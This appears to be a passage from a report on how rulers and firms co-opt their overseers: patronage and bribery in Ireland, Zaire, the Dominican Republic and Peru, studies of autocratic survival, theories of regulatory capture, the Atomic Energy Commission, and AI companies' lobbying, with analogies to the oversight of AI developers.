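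As long as an AI project depends on the continuing work of engineers, chip suppliers and allied states, it is more like the ruler who lives on what his subjects produce. Setting them against one another may win the project a vote but lose it a year of their joint work. A project that already has its money, chips and a finished model has less to lose from their quarrels.

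## How have rulers split opposing elites with patronage, and when did it fail?

In the divide-and-rule model of Acemoglu and colleagues, the ruler never has to pay the bribe that protects him. Real rulers usually gave their opponents cash, titles, offices or pardons. A few left records detailed enough to show what each opponent received and whether he remained loyal.

### The Irish Parliament, 1799 and 1800

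William Pitt, the British prime minister, wanted to merge the Irish Parliament in Dublin into the one in London. Britain was at war with France, and he thought only a union would settle the unrest in Ireland. The plan required the Irish Parliament to consent to its own abolition. According to EBSCO's *Act of Union (1800)*, the plan was so unpopular in 1799 that the government could not introduce its bill in Dublin.

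Many members of the Irish Parliament sat for small boroughs whose owners picked the member and could sell the seat. Union would cut 300 seats to about 100, so the government offered to pay the owners for the valuable property they would lose. Library Ireland's *The Union (1799-1800)*, an old nationalist history, reports that one owner received £52,000, two others £45,000 each and a fourth £23,000. It gives a rate of about £15,000 a seat, which would come to £3 million for 200 seats. Other accounts give a much lower total, so £15,000 was more probably the price of a borough with two seats. Lord Castlereagh, the chief secretary who managed the campaign, spent over £1 million on the boroughs, according to Library Ireland's *State of Ireland during the Eighteenth Century*. He had estimated the cost of the whole measure at £1.5 million, to be raised in Ireland, according to Library Ireland's *The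 Union (2)*.

The question of union with Great Britain did not come before the Irish Parliament between May 1799 and January 1800, which gave ministers time to try to win over individual members. They created and promoted peers, gave out pensions and well-paid posts with few duties, and dismissed office-holders who opposed the union. On 6 February 1800 the Irish House of Commons voted for it by 158 to 115. The union would have lost if 22 of the members who voted for it had voted against it.

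Historians disagree about how much of this was bribery. The Irish Times' *A history of Ireland in 100 objects* reports that the government spent £32,336 of secret service money on votes, although the law allowed only £5,000 for domestic use. History Ireland's *An Act of Power & Corruption* traces the dispute. In 1966 G. C. Bolton argued that outright bribery played at most a minor part, and that compensation for boroughs, patronage and the question of Catholic rights mattered far more. Published secret service accounts then seemed to rule out illegal payments. The historian Wilkinson later found evidence of such payments and of an elaborate effort to hide them, but he does not claim that corruption decided the vote. The secret money came to about 3 per cent of what the borough owners received, which supports his caution.

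The compensation met the owners' objection by paying them for the property they lost. It did not address the objections of people who had no seat to sell and wanted a parliament in Dublin for other reasons. The historian William Lecky, who supported the union, still called the way the government secured it "a crime of the deepest turpitude".

### Mobutu's pardons and Trujillo's letters

Joseph Mobutu seized power in the Congo in 1965 and held it for 32 years. He came from a small ethnic group and had few natural supporters outside his home province. The people best placed to remove him were his own ministers, party leaders and officers, and he rewarded them with offices he could take back. Acemoglu and colleagues base much of their account of his methods on a 1985 study by Turner and Young. Mobutu reorganised the Political Bureau of his single party a dozen times in its first decade. Only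 six people appeared on at least half of the membership lists, and only Mobutu appeared on all of them. Of the 212 leaders of those years, 29 went straight from their posts to prison, and Mobutu removed another 26 for disloyalty or dishonesty.

Under Mobutu, prison rarely ended a political career. Nguza Karl-i-Bond opposed Mobutu in the 1960s, then joined him in the 1970s and became foreign minister. The regime sentenced him to death for treason in 1977, then released him in 1979 and made him prime minister. By 1981 he was in exile, where he became known for a book about the regime. By 1985 he was back in favour, and he went to Washington as ambassador.

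Mobutu's pardons mattered as much as his arrests, because a disgraced minister who expects to return has a reason to wait quietly. An ambitious man without a post has a reason to want the present holder gone but the system kept, so Mobutu could use one ministry to win over several rivals in turn. *The Dictator's Inner Circle* (Francois, Rainer and Trebbi, 2014) offers another reason to rotate ministers. In its model, a minister becomes more useful to the leader with experience, but also more able to stage a coup.

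Rotating officials between posts did Mobutu little harm but badly damaged the country. Officials who expected to move within months had no reason to learn their jobs, and one scholar described the result as deliberate, "organized disorganization". Income per head in 1992 was less than half its level at independence in 1960, though Mobutu's looting and his seizure of foreign firms account for much of the fall. Rotation did divide the elite, and Turner and Young thought it helped explain why no systematic opposition ever formed at the top of the state.

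Rafael Trujillo, who dominated the Dominican Republic from 1930 to 1961, required members of Congress to sign undated resignation letters when they took office. He could have a letter delivered whenever he liked, and some members reportedly received theirs in the middle of a speech. Between 1942 and 1947, there were 32 resignations from the 19-seat Senate and 139 from the 42-seat lower house. Trujillo kept similar letters for government employees, some of whom arrived at work to find that their resignations had been submitted.

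The letters cost Trujillo nothing and allowed him to remove a member who objected the same day, before the member could find allies. The member would then have to earn a living in an economy that Trujillo largely owned. By the end of the regime, the family controlled almost 80 per cent of industrial production, and about 60 per cent of the labour force depended on Trujillo directly or indirectly. Banks refused loans to his opponents, and their electricity failed.

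The Dominican Congress had no veto in practice, because one man could replace its members before they could vote against him. An analyst could not have learned this from the constitution alone. Similarly, anyone who assesses an AI company's safety board needs to know who can dismiss its members and on what notice.

Trujillo fits the model of divide and rule less neatly than Mobutu does, because he had neither great mineral wealth nor much foreign aid to pay for a counter-offer. To explain his hold on power, Acemoglu and colleagues point to the Dominican Republic's poverty, which made support cheap, and to the lack of an organised elite after occupations by Haiti in the nineteenth century and the United States in the twentieth.

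### What Montesinos paid in Peru

Mobutu and Trujillo ruled countries with weak institutions, but Peru in the 1990s had an opposition in Congress, a constitutional limit on presidential terms, formally independent courts and private television. Alberto Fujimori, a political novice, won the presidency in 1990 and put Vladimiro Montesinos in charge of the national intelligence service. Montesinos had lost his army commission on charges of selling secrets and then worked as a lawyer for Colombian drug dealers. From 1998 to 2000, his main aim was to win Fujimori a third term.

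Montesinos bribed people systematically and kept records. He demanded receipts, had many recipients sign contracts and filmed the meetings. In *How to Subvert Democracy*, McMillan and Zoido (2004) used these records, along with testimony, congressional reports and interviews, to compile a list of bribe prices. Montesinos dealt with more than 1,600 people. His money came from a secret intelligence budget that grew more than fiftyfold in ten years, from the armed forces and the interior ministry, and from partners in arms deals. His bookkeeper put the flow of money in 2000 at 8 to 9 million dollars a month.

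| Check on the government | Whom Montesinos needed | Usual monthly price | Estimated monthly total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Congress | 10 of the 69 opposition members | $5,000 to $20,000 | Under $300,000 |
| Courts | Three of five Supreme Court judges, and selected judges elsewhere | $5,000 to $10,000 | About $250,000 |
| Television | Every widely watched private channel | $500,000 to $1.5 million for each of the three largest | Over $3 million |

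The total for judges is the least certain figure, because McMillan and Zoido could not establish how often each judge was paid and had to estimate the sums for 26 of them. This matters little because the gap is so large, with the most popular channel alone receiving about five times as much as all the opposition politicians together.

Montesinos offered favors as well as cash. One judge on the National Elections Board negotiated jobs for his wife and son and an education in the United States for his daughter, and Montesinos added a first-class air ticket. Generals received promotions. Television owners got help with lawsuits and debts, and the state became the country's biggest advertiser.

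Neither side of a bribe can sue if the other breaks the deal. Montesinos therefore paid in monthly instalments, so that anyone who defected lost the rest. One television channel also had to give him a letter of credit equal to its monthly fee, which he would destroy once the channel had done its part. If he paid late, he owed a penalty of 1 per cent a day. In return, he could review each day's news before it was broadcast, and the channel could not mention candidates without his written approval. Both sides had reason to fear the films of the payments. The films also protected Montesinos from Fujimori, who could not dismiss a man with so much evidence.

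Montesinos did not always bargain as hard as he could. When a congressman rejected his first offer and asked for four times as much, Montesinos agreed. McMillan and Zoido suggest that he left people some profit so that they would want to keep dealing with him.

### Why television cost the most

Television owners received larger bribes than judges partly because they were richer and took more money to tempt, although several channels were deep in debt, which made their owners more willing to sell. McMillan and Zoido put more weight on bargaining power. Fujimori's party won 51 of the 120 seats in Congress in 2000, so Montesinos needed ten more for a majority. He persuaded twelve members to change parties and paid five others to stay in their own parties and inform on their colleagues. With two votes to spare, no single defector could threaten to bring down the majority by going back.

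Montesinos had similar choices in the courts. By 1997 a reform had made 73 per cent of judges provisional, so the government could dismiss them, and he could influence which lower judges heard a sensitive case. But if he bought every large television channel except one, that channel could still broadcast the story. Each owner could therefore hold out for a large share of what Montesinos stood to gain, as could an overseer able to halt an AI project alone.

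Punishing a channel was also politically damaging. In 1997 Channel 2 reported that intelligence agents had been tortured for talking about the service, and that Montesinos's income far exceeded his salary. Its main owner, Baruch Ivcher, later said he had turned down a $19 million bribe. The government took away his Peruvian citizenship, which disqualified him from owning a channel, and a friendly judge gave control to minority shareholders. Demonstrators filled streets in Lima, Peru's Catholic bishops protested, the US House of Representatives passed a resolution, and Fujimori withdrew Peru from the jurisdiction of the Inter-American Court of Human Rights. The remaining owners could see that the government would rather bribe them than go through this again.

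McMillan and Zoido also argue that television was worth more to Montesinos. Judges and opposition politicians are dangerous to a government mainly because they can expose it to the public, and a citizen is more likely to protest if she knows that many others have heard the same news. Let V(M, J) be the value of Montesinos's position, where M is 1 if he controls the media and J is 1 if he controls the judges, and each is 0 otherwise. Their claim is that

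V(1, 1) > V(1, 0) > 0, while V(0, 1) = 0.

As an invented example, suppose that controlling both the media and the judges is worth 7 to Montesinos, controlling only the media is worth 5, and controlling only the judges is worth nothing. He would then pay at most 2 for the judges if he already had the media, but up to 7 for the media if he already had the judges.

The prices do not prove this ranking, because a price shows only the least that the buyer thought the purchase was worth. Montesinos may have valued the judges at far more than he paid them. The judges on the National Elections Board overrode the constitution to let Fujimori stand again, and without them his control of television would have been worth much less in 2000. Judges in general could be bought cheaply because there were many to choose from. An AI company that spends more on one group of overseers than another may likewise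 be doing so because that group has more bargaining power. How Montesinos spent his time is better evidence for McMillan and Zoido's view. By his own account, he met television executives every day at 12.30 to plan the evening news, and he timed how much of it favoured the government.

### How the system fell

The one television channel Montesinos did not bribe was Channel N, a cable service with a few tens of thousands of subscribers. It belonged to *El Comercio*, a newspaper that one family had controlled since 1898. He had dismissed the paper because it printed only 80,000 copies. The paper might have refused a bribe anyway, because its finances were sound and the family cared about its reputation.

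On 14 September 2000, three and a half months after Fujimori's re-election, an opposition congressman showed a film at a press conference in Lima of Montesinos paying another congressman $15,000 to change sides. Montesinos's bookkeeper had taken the tape from his office. Channel N broadcast it repeatedly, and activists put up large screens in the streets for people who did not subscribe. Montesinos ordered the other channels to play the story down and threatened to take their owners down with him. They soon showed the film too, perhaps because so many people already knew about it that keeping quiet would no longer have protected anyone. Fujimori fled to Japan and resigned by fax.

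The records Montesinos had used to keep the people he bribed in line became his opponents' proof of corruption. For years he had answered newspapers' accusations against the government with denials and counter-accusations, but he could not deny a film of himself handing over a bribe.

Exposure alone might not have been enough. Growth had averaged only 1.2 per cent a year from 1998 to 2000, and the rigged election had already prompted street protests. In Ukraine in 2000, an opposition politician released recordings in which President Leonid Kuchma ordered officials to harass opponents and manipulate the vote. Thousands demonstrated, but Kuchma waited them out and stayed in office.

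### Favours that strengthened an opposition

A ruler who brings opponents inside the regime may give them a better place from which to resist. Gandhi and Przeworski (2007), in *Authoritarian Institutions and the Survival of Autocrats*, describe how Brazil's military rulers set up one party to support them in the legislature and another to act as an official opposition. In 1967 and 1968 these parties rejected a tax bill and a trade bill, and refused to lift the immunity of a member whom the military wanted to prosecute for insulting the armed forces in a speech. In Poland, the workers' movement could organise because it had standing inside the Communist Party, and workers later became the regime's most serious opponents. Defeats like Brazil's are rare. Autocrats get more than 96 per cent of their proposals through their legislatures, though that figure leaves out changes members made before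 the vote.

Favours to some people can also turn those left out against the ruler. In *Minority Presidents, Coups, Civil Wars and Patronage in Africa*, Manda (2024) asks why African presidents from ethnic minorities face as many coup attempts as other presidents but lose office to fewer of them. He argues that these presidents appoint more people from their own group to the cabinet, which protects them from coups but makes civil war more likely. They favour their own group less in the most visible posts, such as finance and defence, where others would resent it.

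Governments have often tried to keep power by buying off urban consumers. *Rethinking Coup Risk*, which covers 44 African countries from 1960 to 2000, argues that this makes military coups more likely and that leaders protect themselves better by allying with established rural elites. On this view, heavy spending on patronage can make a government less safe if the money goes to people who cannot or will not defend it.

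### Do autocrats who share power last longer?

Individual cases cannot show how often patronage works, so Gandhi and Przeworski studied autocrats in 139 countries from 1946 to 1996. They reason that a ruler can hand out money and privileges privately, but that bargaining over policy requires a forum, such as a legislature with parties, where opponents can state demands without appearing to rebel.

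They scored each country in each year 0 if no party sat in a legislature, 1 if a single party did, and 2 if at least one other party sat there independently. They then estimated the score that each ruler's situation called for. Rulers scored higher if they had inherited parties from their predecessors, if their regimes had gone through more leaders, or if more of the world was democratic. They scored lower if the country depended on mineral exports. Civilian rulers, who had neither an army nor a royal court to govern through, scored higher than generals and kings. The full statistical model assigned the right score to 63 per cent of the 3,518 country-years. Always guessing the most common score would have been right for 37 per cent.

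The survival test compared the legislatures 354 former rulers had with those they needed, judging need only by the measures of threat. Rulers whose legislatures met or exceeded that need lasted 8.38 years on average, while those whose legislatures fell short lasted 3.30. The difference of about five years is eight times its standard error, so chance is a very unlikely explanation.

Other explanations are possible. Creating parties and a legislature takes time, so a ruler who falls in his second year may have none simply because he fell early. Consistent with this, the 22 rulers in the most threatened category who had no legislative parties lasted 1.86 years on average, barely long enough to hold an election. A secure ruler may also tolerate parties because they cannot hurt him, in which case his security would explain the parties. The 166 rulers who offered more than the threat required lasted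 longest, an average of 9.36 years, as one would expect if strong rulers could safely make concessions.

Gandhi and Przeworski reply that rulers who offered too little made mistakes. If these rulers had known something that the researchers did not, they should have survived as long as the others. This reply rests on the doubtful assumption that threats from inside the elite are independent of threats from outside it. A general who wants the presidency may well act when crowds are already on the streets. Rivals inside the elite are also the more common danger. Of 388 autocrats who were killed or lost office while alive, 306 were succeeded by another autocrat. A legislature built to satisfy outsiders may do little about rivals inside the elite.

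Rulers with a single party lasted an average of 9.13 years, compared with 6.34 for those with none and 5.28 for those with several, although their theory also predicted that rulers who matched the threat would last equally long whatever its size. The article calls the single-party rulers' lead over both other groups statistically significant, but the standard errors in its notes do not support this. The gap of 2.79 years between one party and none has a standard error of 2.11, and a gap normally has to be about twice its standard error to be significant. The gap between one party and several is close to that threshold, so the longer rule of single-party rulers may be less of a puzzle for the theory than the averages suggest.

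Boix and Svolik (2009) give a reason to expect causation in both directions. In their account, parties and legislatures help a ruler and his allies trust each other, because each can see more of what the other is doing. But this works only while the allies can credibly threaten to rebel. When power shifts strongly towards the dictator, he abandons the institutions, so their presence partly reflects an existing balance of power. Ezrow and Frantz (2011), in *State Institutions and the Survival of Dictatorships*, report that regimes with parties and legislatures also cope better with changes of leader. This suggests the benefit does not depend wholly on one strong man, though an already stable regime would show the same pattern.

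### Cabinet seats in Africa

A ruler can also share power by appointing more ministers. In a 2009 study of African governments, the political scientist Leonardo Arriola treated the growth of cabinets as a form of patronage and linked it to leaders' survival in office. The idea is that each new post gives someone with followers a salary, a budget and a reason to prefer the present leader to an unknown successor. A larger cabinet can reduce the danger of revolt by groups outside the government, while how its posts are divided affects whether the ministers themselves plot a coup.

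Here, too, cause and effect are hard to separate. Large cabinets may seem to cause trouble when a leader who already fears a coup appoints ministers in a hurry, or seem to protect a leader when plentiful revenue pays for both more ministers and better-paid soldiers. Arriola noted that scholars often cite patronage as a cause of both stability and instability. *Dominant Party Rule, Elections and Cabinet Instability in African Autocracies* partly explains this by arguing that leaders can reshuffle ministers safely in some types of regime but not in others. If so, rotating ministers as constantly as Mobutu did might have ended the rule of a leader in a different type of regime.

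The choice of cases adds a further bias. Mobutu and Trujillo attract attention because they lasted for three decades, while few people study Léon Cantave, who held power in Haiti for five days in 1957. Scholars who study only survivors cannot tell whether rulers who fell quickly had tried the same methods. The evidence from Peru has the opposite bias, because it became public when the scheme collapsed. Historians have much less evidence of bribes that nobody filmed and offers that people refused in private.

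## How does a regulator come to serve the firms it oversees?

A regulator can come to favour the firms it oversees without being bribed, so there may be no payment to expose. Montesinos, by contrast, had to pay Peru's judges and broadcasters every month, and his system collapsed after a film showed him handing over a bribe. In *Conclusion*, the last chapter of a 2014 volume they edited, Moss and Carpenter suspect that illegal purchases of influence are the exception in the United States. They think unspoken exchanges are more common, in which an official acts with a campaign contribution or a later job in mind. Officials who have come to share an industry's outlook may favour it without any exchange.

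### Stigler's market for regulation

The best-known explanation is *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), in which the Chicago economist George Stigler argued that industries usually obtain their own regulation and that it works mainly to their advantage.

Only the state can legally take people's money or forbid them to do business, and every industry wants to use those powers. Stigler listed four kinds of help: subsidies, barriers to new competitors, price-fixing, and measures that affect related products, as when butter producers try to suppress margarine. He expected any industry with enough political power to seek control over entry, because a cash subsidy attracts new firms that take a share of it. He cited the US limits on oil imports, which he thought cost Americans $5 billion or more a year but were worth only as much to the industry as $2.5 billion in cash.

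Consumers far outnumbered oil companies, but each had little at stake in the import quotas. The $5 billion cost, spread over about 200 million Americans, came to $25 each. A company that received a hundredth of the industry's $2.5 billion gain would have collected $25 million. Few citizens would study the quotas to save $25, and they could not vote on them separately because they chose representatives who decided hundreds of other questions too.

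ProMarket (2021), a publication of the University of Chicago's Stigler Center, explains that Stigler took from the economist Mancur Olson the idea that a small group of producers can act together more easily. A consumer who campaigns against quotas bears the whole burden but shares the benefit with everyone else. Politicians need votes and resources, and an organised industry can supply both. Stigler reasoned that if a representative refused favours to ten large industries, all ten would work to elect someone more obliging. He therefore thought it as pointless to criticise the Interstate Commerce Commission for favouring the railways as to criticise a grocery chain for selling groceries, since the Commission would change its behaviour only if its political support changed.

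He tested the theory on state limits on truck weight. Every state had such limits by the early 1930s, and the railways wanted them low because trucks were taking their short-distance freight. Limits were higher in states where farmers had more trucks, where the average rail haul was longer (so trucks competed less with trains) and where the roads were better. Together these factors explained half of the variation in limits for four-wheel trucks and a quarter for six-wheel trucks. Texas and Louisiana allowed loads of 14,000 pounds on trucks that served only one railway station, but 7,000 on those that served two or more and so competed with the trains.

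The rule in Texas and Louisiana is hard to explain without the railways. The comparison across states is weaker evidence, because states with long rail hauls also tend to be large and thinly populated, and their legislators may have had other reasons to allow heavy trucks. Stigler also expected large and urban occupations to obtain licensing laws earlier. He tested this on 11 occupations. Nine of his 22 estimates were statistically significant, all nine in the expected direction, but he conceded that the results were not robust.

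Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, point out that Stigler's article never uses the phrase "regulatory capture", although readers now identify it with the idea. A ProMarket essay for the article's fiftieth anniversary lists overclaiming first among the article's five main weaknesses. Another ProMarket essay notes that the theory doesn't account for groups such as Greenpeace, which influence environmental rules without selling anything, and that ideology, ignorance or an agency's narrow mission can also produce bad rules.

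### Weaker rules as well as fewer rivals

The firms in Stigler's account wanted regulation because it kept competitors out. In recent decades, companies have more often fought health, safety and environmental rules that cut into their profits. *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (Carpenter and Moss, 2014) uses the term "corrosive capture" for cases where organised firms make rules or their enforcement weaker than the law intended or the public interest requires. One of the book's plausible examples involves two federal banking agencies that ruled in the 1990s and early 2000s that state mortgage laws did not bind the banks they supervised.

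A leading AI developer could want to capture a regulator both to strengthen some rules and to weaken others. It might welcome an expensive licence that small competitors cannot afford while lobbying against inspections of its own models. *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) reports interviews with 17 AI policy experts, who worried mainly about missing, weak or lopsided rules.

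The remedy depends on the kind of capture. If firms use a rule only to shut out competitors, abolishing it helps consumers, and Stigler's followers have often recommended this. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, reaches a similar conclusion about AI. He expects the largest technology companies to shape any rules written for them, so he prefers that courts apply the general law of harm, fraud and contract. But if firms have weakened a rule that protects the public, abolishing it would benefit those firms by removing the protection that remains.

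Carpenter and Moss therefore ask how much of a rule's value capture destroys. Let B be the benefit of a regulation, K its cost, C the loss due to capture, and η the smallest net benefit that makes the regulation worth having. Capture is strong if

B − K − C < η,

and weak otherwise. Suppose inspections of AI developers prevent harm worth 100 and cost 60, and that any net benefit above zero is enough. If the developers' influence removes 15 of the benefit, the public still gains 25 and would lose by ending the inspections. If it removes 50, the public is worse off by 10, and the government should end the inspections or start again with a new agency.

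Moss and Carpenter suspect that capture is weak or absent in most regulation. They rely largely on American case studies, many of them in their own book, and had little other evidence to draw on. Ernesto Dal Bó concluded in a 2006 review that evidence on the causes and consequences of capture was scarce.

### What regulators know, and whom they know

A regulator of a complex technology gets much of its information from the firms it oversees. An AI developer knows how it trained a model, which tests the model failed and what a proposed safeguard would cost. The developer can supply accurate figures and omit the unfavorable ones. It can also submit so much technical material that only well-funded participants can keep up, an advantage the legal scholar Wendy Wagner calls information capture. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) found little sign of this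 in 2,664 public comments on US AI policy, where businesses cited less evidence than other commenters in comments of equal length. However, public comments do not record what developers tell officials in private.

The political scientist Nolan McCarty argues, in the volume edited by Carpenter and Moss, that dependence on industry for information can tilt rules toward firms even if the regulator is entirely loyal to the public. Suppose an agency can ban a technology, which is worth 0 to the public, or leave it unregulated, which is worth −4. With full knowledge it could write rules worth 6, but the firms' selective data lead it to rules worth only 3. Those rules are still its best option, although they favour the firms more than the ideal ones would. Better information would help this agency more than firmer resolve would.

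Regulators also gain from working closely with firms, which can warn them before a rule takes effect that it is impractical. Reiss (2014) objects that calling such relationships "capture" condemns them from the start and so hides their benefits.

Officials may also trust an industry's arguments because of who makes them. James Kwak calls this cultural capture in *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis* (2014). He argues that regulators are more likely to adopt a position if its advocates seem to belong to their own group, have higher status, or move in the same social networks. A regulator who did her doctorate alongside a developer's chief scientist, considers him the better mathematician and meets him at friends' weddings may give his views more weight than those of a consumer group she has never met, even if no one offers her anything. According to ProMarket, Kwak argues that the financial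 industry won over federal agencies before the 2008 crisis partly by convincing them that deregulation served the public.

Kwak's chapter opens with a 1992 lawsuit in which Barbara Smiley, a Californian, accused Citibank of charging late fees that state law did not allow. During the case, the main regulator of national banks proposed a rule that counted late fees as interest, which national banks may charge on the terms of their home state. The Supreme Court accepted that reading in 1996. The regulator may have proposed the rule because it had absorbed the bank's outlook, or simply because it thought this was the better reading of the law.

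### What it takes to prove capture

Almost every rule leaves some firm better off, so anyone who looks for a winner will find one. Engstrom (2013), in *Corralling Capture*, calls capture a much-abused idea and asks for more rigour. Carpenter and Moss propose that anyone who alleges it should do three things:

1. Define the public interest in a way that evidence or argument could show to be wrong.
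2. Show that policy moved away from that interest and towards the industry's.
3. Show that the industry intended the move and acted effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it.

An AI agency might cut its safety review of new models from 90 days to 30 after six meetings with developers. The meetings show that the developers had access, and they had a motive because they profit from releasing models sooner, but neither fact proves capture. If the shorter review catches the same flaws, the change may have served the public. Even if it misses some, the agency may have shortened it because the legislature ordered faster reviews or cut the agency's staff. To establish capture, an investigator would need evidence such as test records showing what the shorter review missed, and drafts showing that the agency copied a developer's proposal over its own engineers' objections.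 If the developers had lobbied for the staff cuts, the investigator would have to look for capture in the legislature.

Much of the older evidence fails this test. In 1892 the corporate lawyer Richard Olney wrote to a railway president, advising him not to seek the abolition of the Interstate Commerce Commission. Olney argued that the Commission would satisfy the public's demand for supervision while supervising almost nothing, and that it would become more sympathetic to the railways as it aged. The letter shows only what one observer with a stake in the outcome predicted, though scholars have quoted it ever since as proof that the railways captured the Commission.

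A decision that looks like regulatory capture sometimes reflects broad agreement. In 1927 the Federal Radio Commission refused to widen the broadcast band. Every major group, including listeners and manufacturers, supported the refusal because it kept costs down and protected the quality of reception. Later writers attributed it to the quiet influence of established stations that wanted to keep rivals out, but David Moss and Jonathan Decker found no evidence that the stations had tried to exert improper influence.

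The strongest American case of a regulator serving the firms it oversees is the Civil Aeronautics Board. According to Stigler, by 1971 the Board had not allowed a new trunk airline since its creation in 1938. A senior Justice Department official told a Senate hearing in 1975 that regulatory agencies had generally used their discretion in favour of the firms they regulated. Carpenter and Moss accept that the Board's case comes closest to meeting their standard, but say it still lacks proof that the airlines' own actions produced the policy.

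They admit that such a demanding test may miss real cases. It is particularly likely to miss those in which a threat works without being carried out. Dal Bó and Rafael Di Tella have modelled regulators who want to serve the public but fear retaliation from industry. An official who expects a lawsuit or a campaign to cut her budget may weaken a rule before any company has acted, and an investigator would then find no action to record. Similarly, the two groups in Acemoglu and colleagues' model never challenge a ruler whose response they can predict. Requiring intent also makes capture narrower than co-optation, which can happen when everyone means well.

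The standard therefore suits a historian reaching a verdict better than a government deciding whether officials may own shares in the companies they regulate. A government can act on the risk, as it does when it bars judges from hearing their relatives' cases.

### What the revolving door changes

In 2011 a member of the Federal Communications Commission left for a senior post at Comcast, a cable company the Commission regulates. She had cast a pivotal vote in a series of decisions that favoured the industry. Carpenter and Moss treat the case as plausible but unproven capture, since Comcast may have rewarded her votes or simply hired someone whose views it already liked. An official who hopes for such a job may also have reason to be strict, because a company may pay well for someone who has shown she knows the rules thoroughly.

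Researchers have studied many careers together rather than single cases. In *Revolving Door Lobbyists*, Blanes i Vidal, Draca and Fons-Rosen (2012) asked whether clients pay former government staff for what they know or whom they know. They measured how the revenue of lobbyists who had worked for a US senator changed when that senator left office. These lobbyists understood legislation as well as before but had lost a connection, and their revenue fell by 24 per cent, immediately and for the long term. In an earlier summary, Blanes i Vidal and colleagues put the loss at 20 per cent, or $177,000 a year.

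Marginal Revolution's *The Value of Political Connections* (2010) quotes two of the study's checks. The fall in business when a senator left was out of line with earlier trends, and it also appeared in a small set of unexpected departures, so the lobbyists' business was probably not already failing for some other reason. Blanes i Vidal and colleagues also found a larger loss when the departing senator had held more powerful committee posts, as one would expect if clients were paying for access to power. The data come from reports that lobbyists must file under a 1995 disclosure law, as Draca notes in later work, so they leave out anyone who lobbies without registering.

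The study is strong evidence that clients value connections, but weaker evidence that they pay for nothing else. A former aide also knows how a particular senator thinks, and that knowledge, like the friendship, loses its value when the senator leaves office. The study did not measure whether the lobbyists changed any law, so clients might be paying for access that gets them a polite hearing but no votes. It also concerns legislators, who write the rules, not the agencies that enforce them.

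In *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (2018), Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann studied the decisions of US patent examiners. Examiners are useful to study because each decides many applications from many firms, and some later go to work for a firm whose applications they handled. Tabakovic and Wollmann found that examiners granted significantly more patents to the firms that later hired them.

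Patent examiners were lenient toward the firms that later hired them, and also toward other firms that might have done so. This suggests that they were trying to please several possible employers, rather than simply approving more work from a firm they admired and were then glad to join. Later inventors cited the resulting patents less often, a sign that the leniency had let weaker inventions through.

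This study comes closer to showing capture than the lobbying study because it measures both a shift in decisions and harm to the public, but it doesn't show that the firms intended either. An examiner can be generous to a possible employer that has never hinted at a job, and the firm may never learn why its applications succeed. An AI evaluator whose staff hope to work for the developers they test could become lenient in the same way, even if no developer approached them.

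### The Atomic Energy Commission

Lawmakers can also build a preference for industry into an agency's duties. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, many commentators called the Minerals Management Service, which oversaw offshore drilling, a captured agency. Christopher Carrigan found that industry had influenced it, but that voters and legislators had also pushed it towards industry and given it the potentially incompatible aims of collecting revenue from drilling and making drilling safe.

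Congress gave an earlier agency, the Atomic Energy Commission, a similar double duty with nuclear power. It created the Commission in 1946 and at first kept reactors in government hands, but in 1954 it allowed companies to own them under licence. From then on the Commission had to help build a civil nuclear industry and protect the public from its dangers. It funded reactor research, helped utilities build early plants and decided whether those plants were safe enough to license. The US Commerce Department is in a comparable position with AI, since it promotes American business and can also halt a model, as it did with Fable 5.

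The 1946 law also set up the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, with nine members from each chamber of Congress. Most federal agencies answer to separate committees in the House and the Senate, and one may object when the other does not. The Joint Committee handled nearly all atomic legislation for both chambers, and the Commission had to keep it "fully and currently informed". Many of the committee's members were committed to atomic power and pressed the Commission to develop reactors faster. Other legislators could rarely challenge them because so much of the subject was secret.

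The conflict between the two duties became public in 1956, when a group of companies wanted to build an experimental reactor, Fermi 1, on Lake Erie near Detroit. The Commission's own safety advisers reported that they did not have enough information to be sure it could run there without danger to the public. The Commission approved construction anyway and did not publish the report. Clinton Anderson, who chaired the Joint Committee, protested. In 1957 Congress required the Commission to publish its advisers' reports and to hold hearings on reactor licences. The same law capped what companies would have to pay after an accident.

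Trade unions took their challenge to the Fermi permit to the Supreme Court, which upheld the permit in 1961. The Court accepted that the Commission could settle the remaining safety questions when the company applied to operate the finished plant. Justice William Douglas objected that by then the millions already invested would weigh in the company's favour. Part of the reactor's fuel melted in 1966, but this caused no serious harm outside the plant.

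The evidence that this was capture is mixed by Carpenter and Moss's standard. The Commission put the project ahead of its advisers' doubts, and the companies gained. But in the 1950s the government often wanted reactors more than the utilities did. Many utilities doubted that nuclear power would be profitable, and companies hesitated to build until Congress limited their liability. The Commission favoured the industry partly because Congress had told it to create one, and such an instruction can leave the public as exposed as capture would.

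By the early 1970s utilities were ordering many reactors, and the Commission's licensing staff struggled to keep up. At hearings on emergency cooling systems in 1972 and 1973, some of the Commission's own experts said they doubted the systems would work as its rules assumed. In 1974 Congress voted to abolish the Commission. A new Nuclear Regulatory Commission took over licensing and safety, and a separate agency took over research and development. Congress abolished the Joint Committee in 1977.

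The new regulator no longer had a duty to promote nuclear power, but it inherited the old Commission's regulatory staff and rules. After a reactor at Three Mile Island partly melted down in 1979, President Carter appointed a commission under the mathematician John Kemeny to investigate. Kemeny's commission found evidence that the old promotional attitude still influenced the regulator, which was so occupied with licensing new plants that it had given too little attention to overall safety.

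## What have AI companies spent on lawmakers, and what did it change?

Congress created a regulator for nuclear power but has not created one for AI, so AI companies direct much of their political effort at the lawmakers who could. Public filings show a good deal of what the companies spend, but it is much harder to find out what they gain from it.

### Two studies of influence

Wei and colleagues also asked their 17 experts, who worried mainly about missing or weak AI rules, how companies influence policy. They sorted the answers, which came from people in universities, government and civil society, using a list of 15 mechanisms. Fifteen experts described agenda-setting, in which companies steer policymakers towards some problems and away from others, or supply the standards and measurements that officials then adopt. Thirteen raised advocacy, which includes private meetings and testimony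 at hearings. Ten raised academic capture, in which companies influence what scholars study, and nine raised information management, in which companies choose what officials learn and when.

A mechanism scores highly in this count if many experts have noticed it, even if it never changed a law. The count also omits the companies' own account of what they do, because of how the experts were chosen. Wei and colleagues set aside bribes and private threats because they considered both less relevant to the United States.

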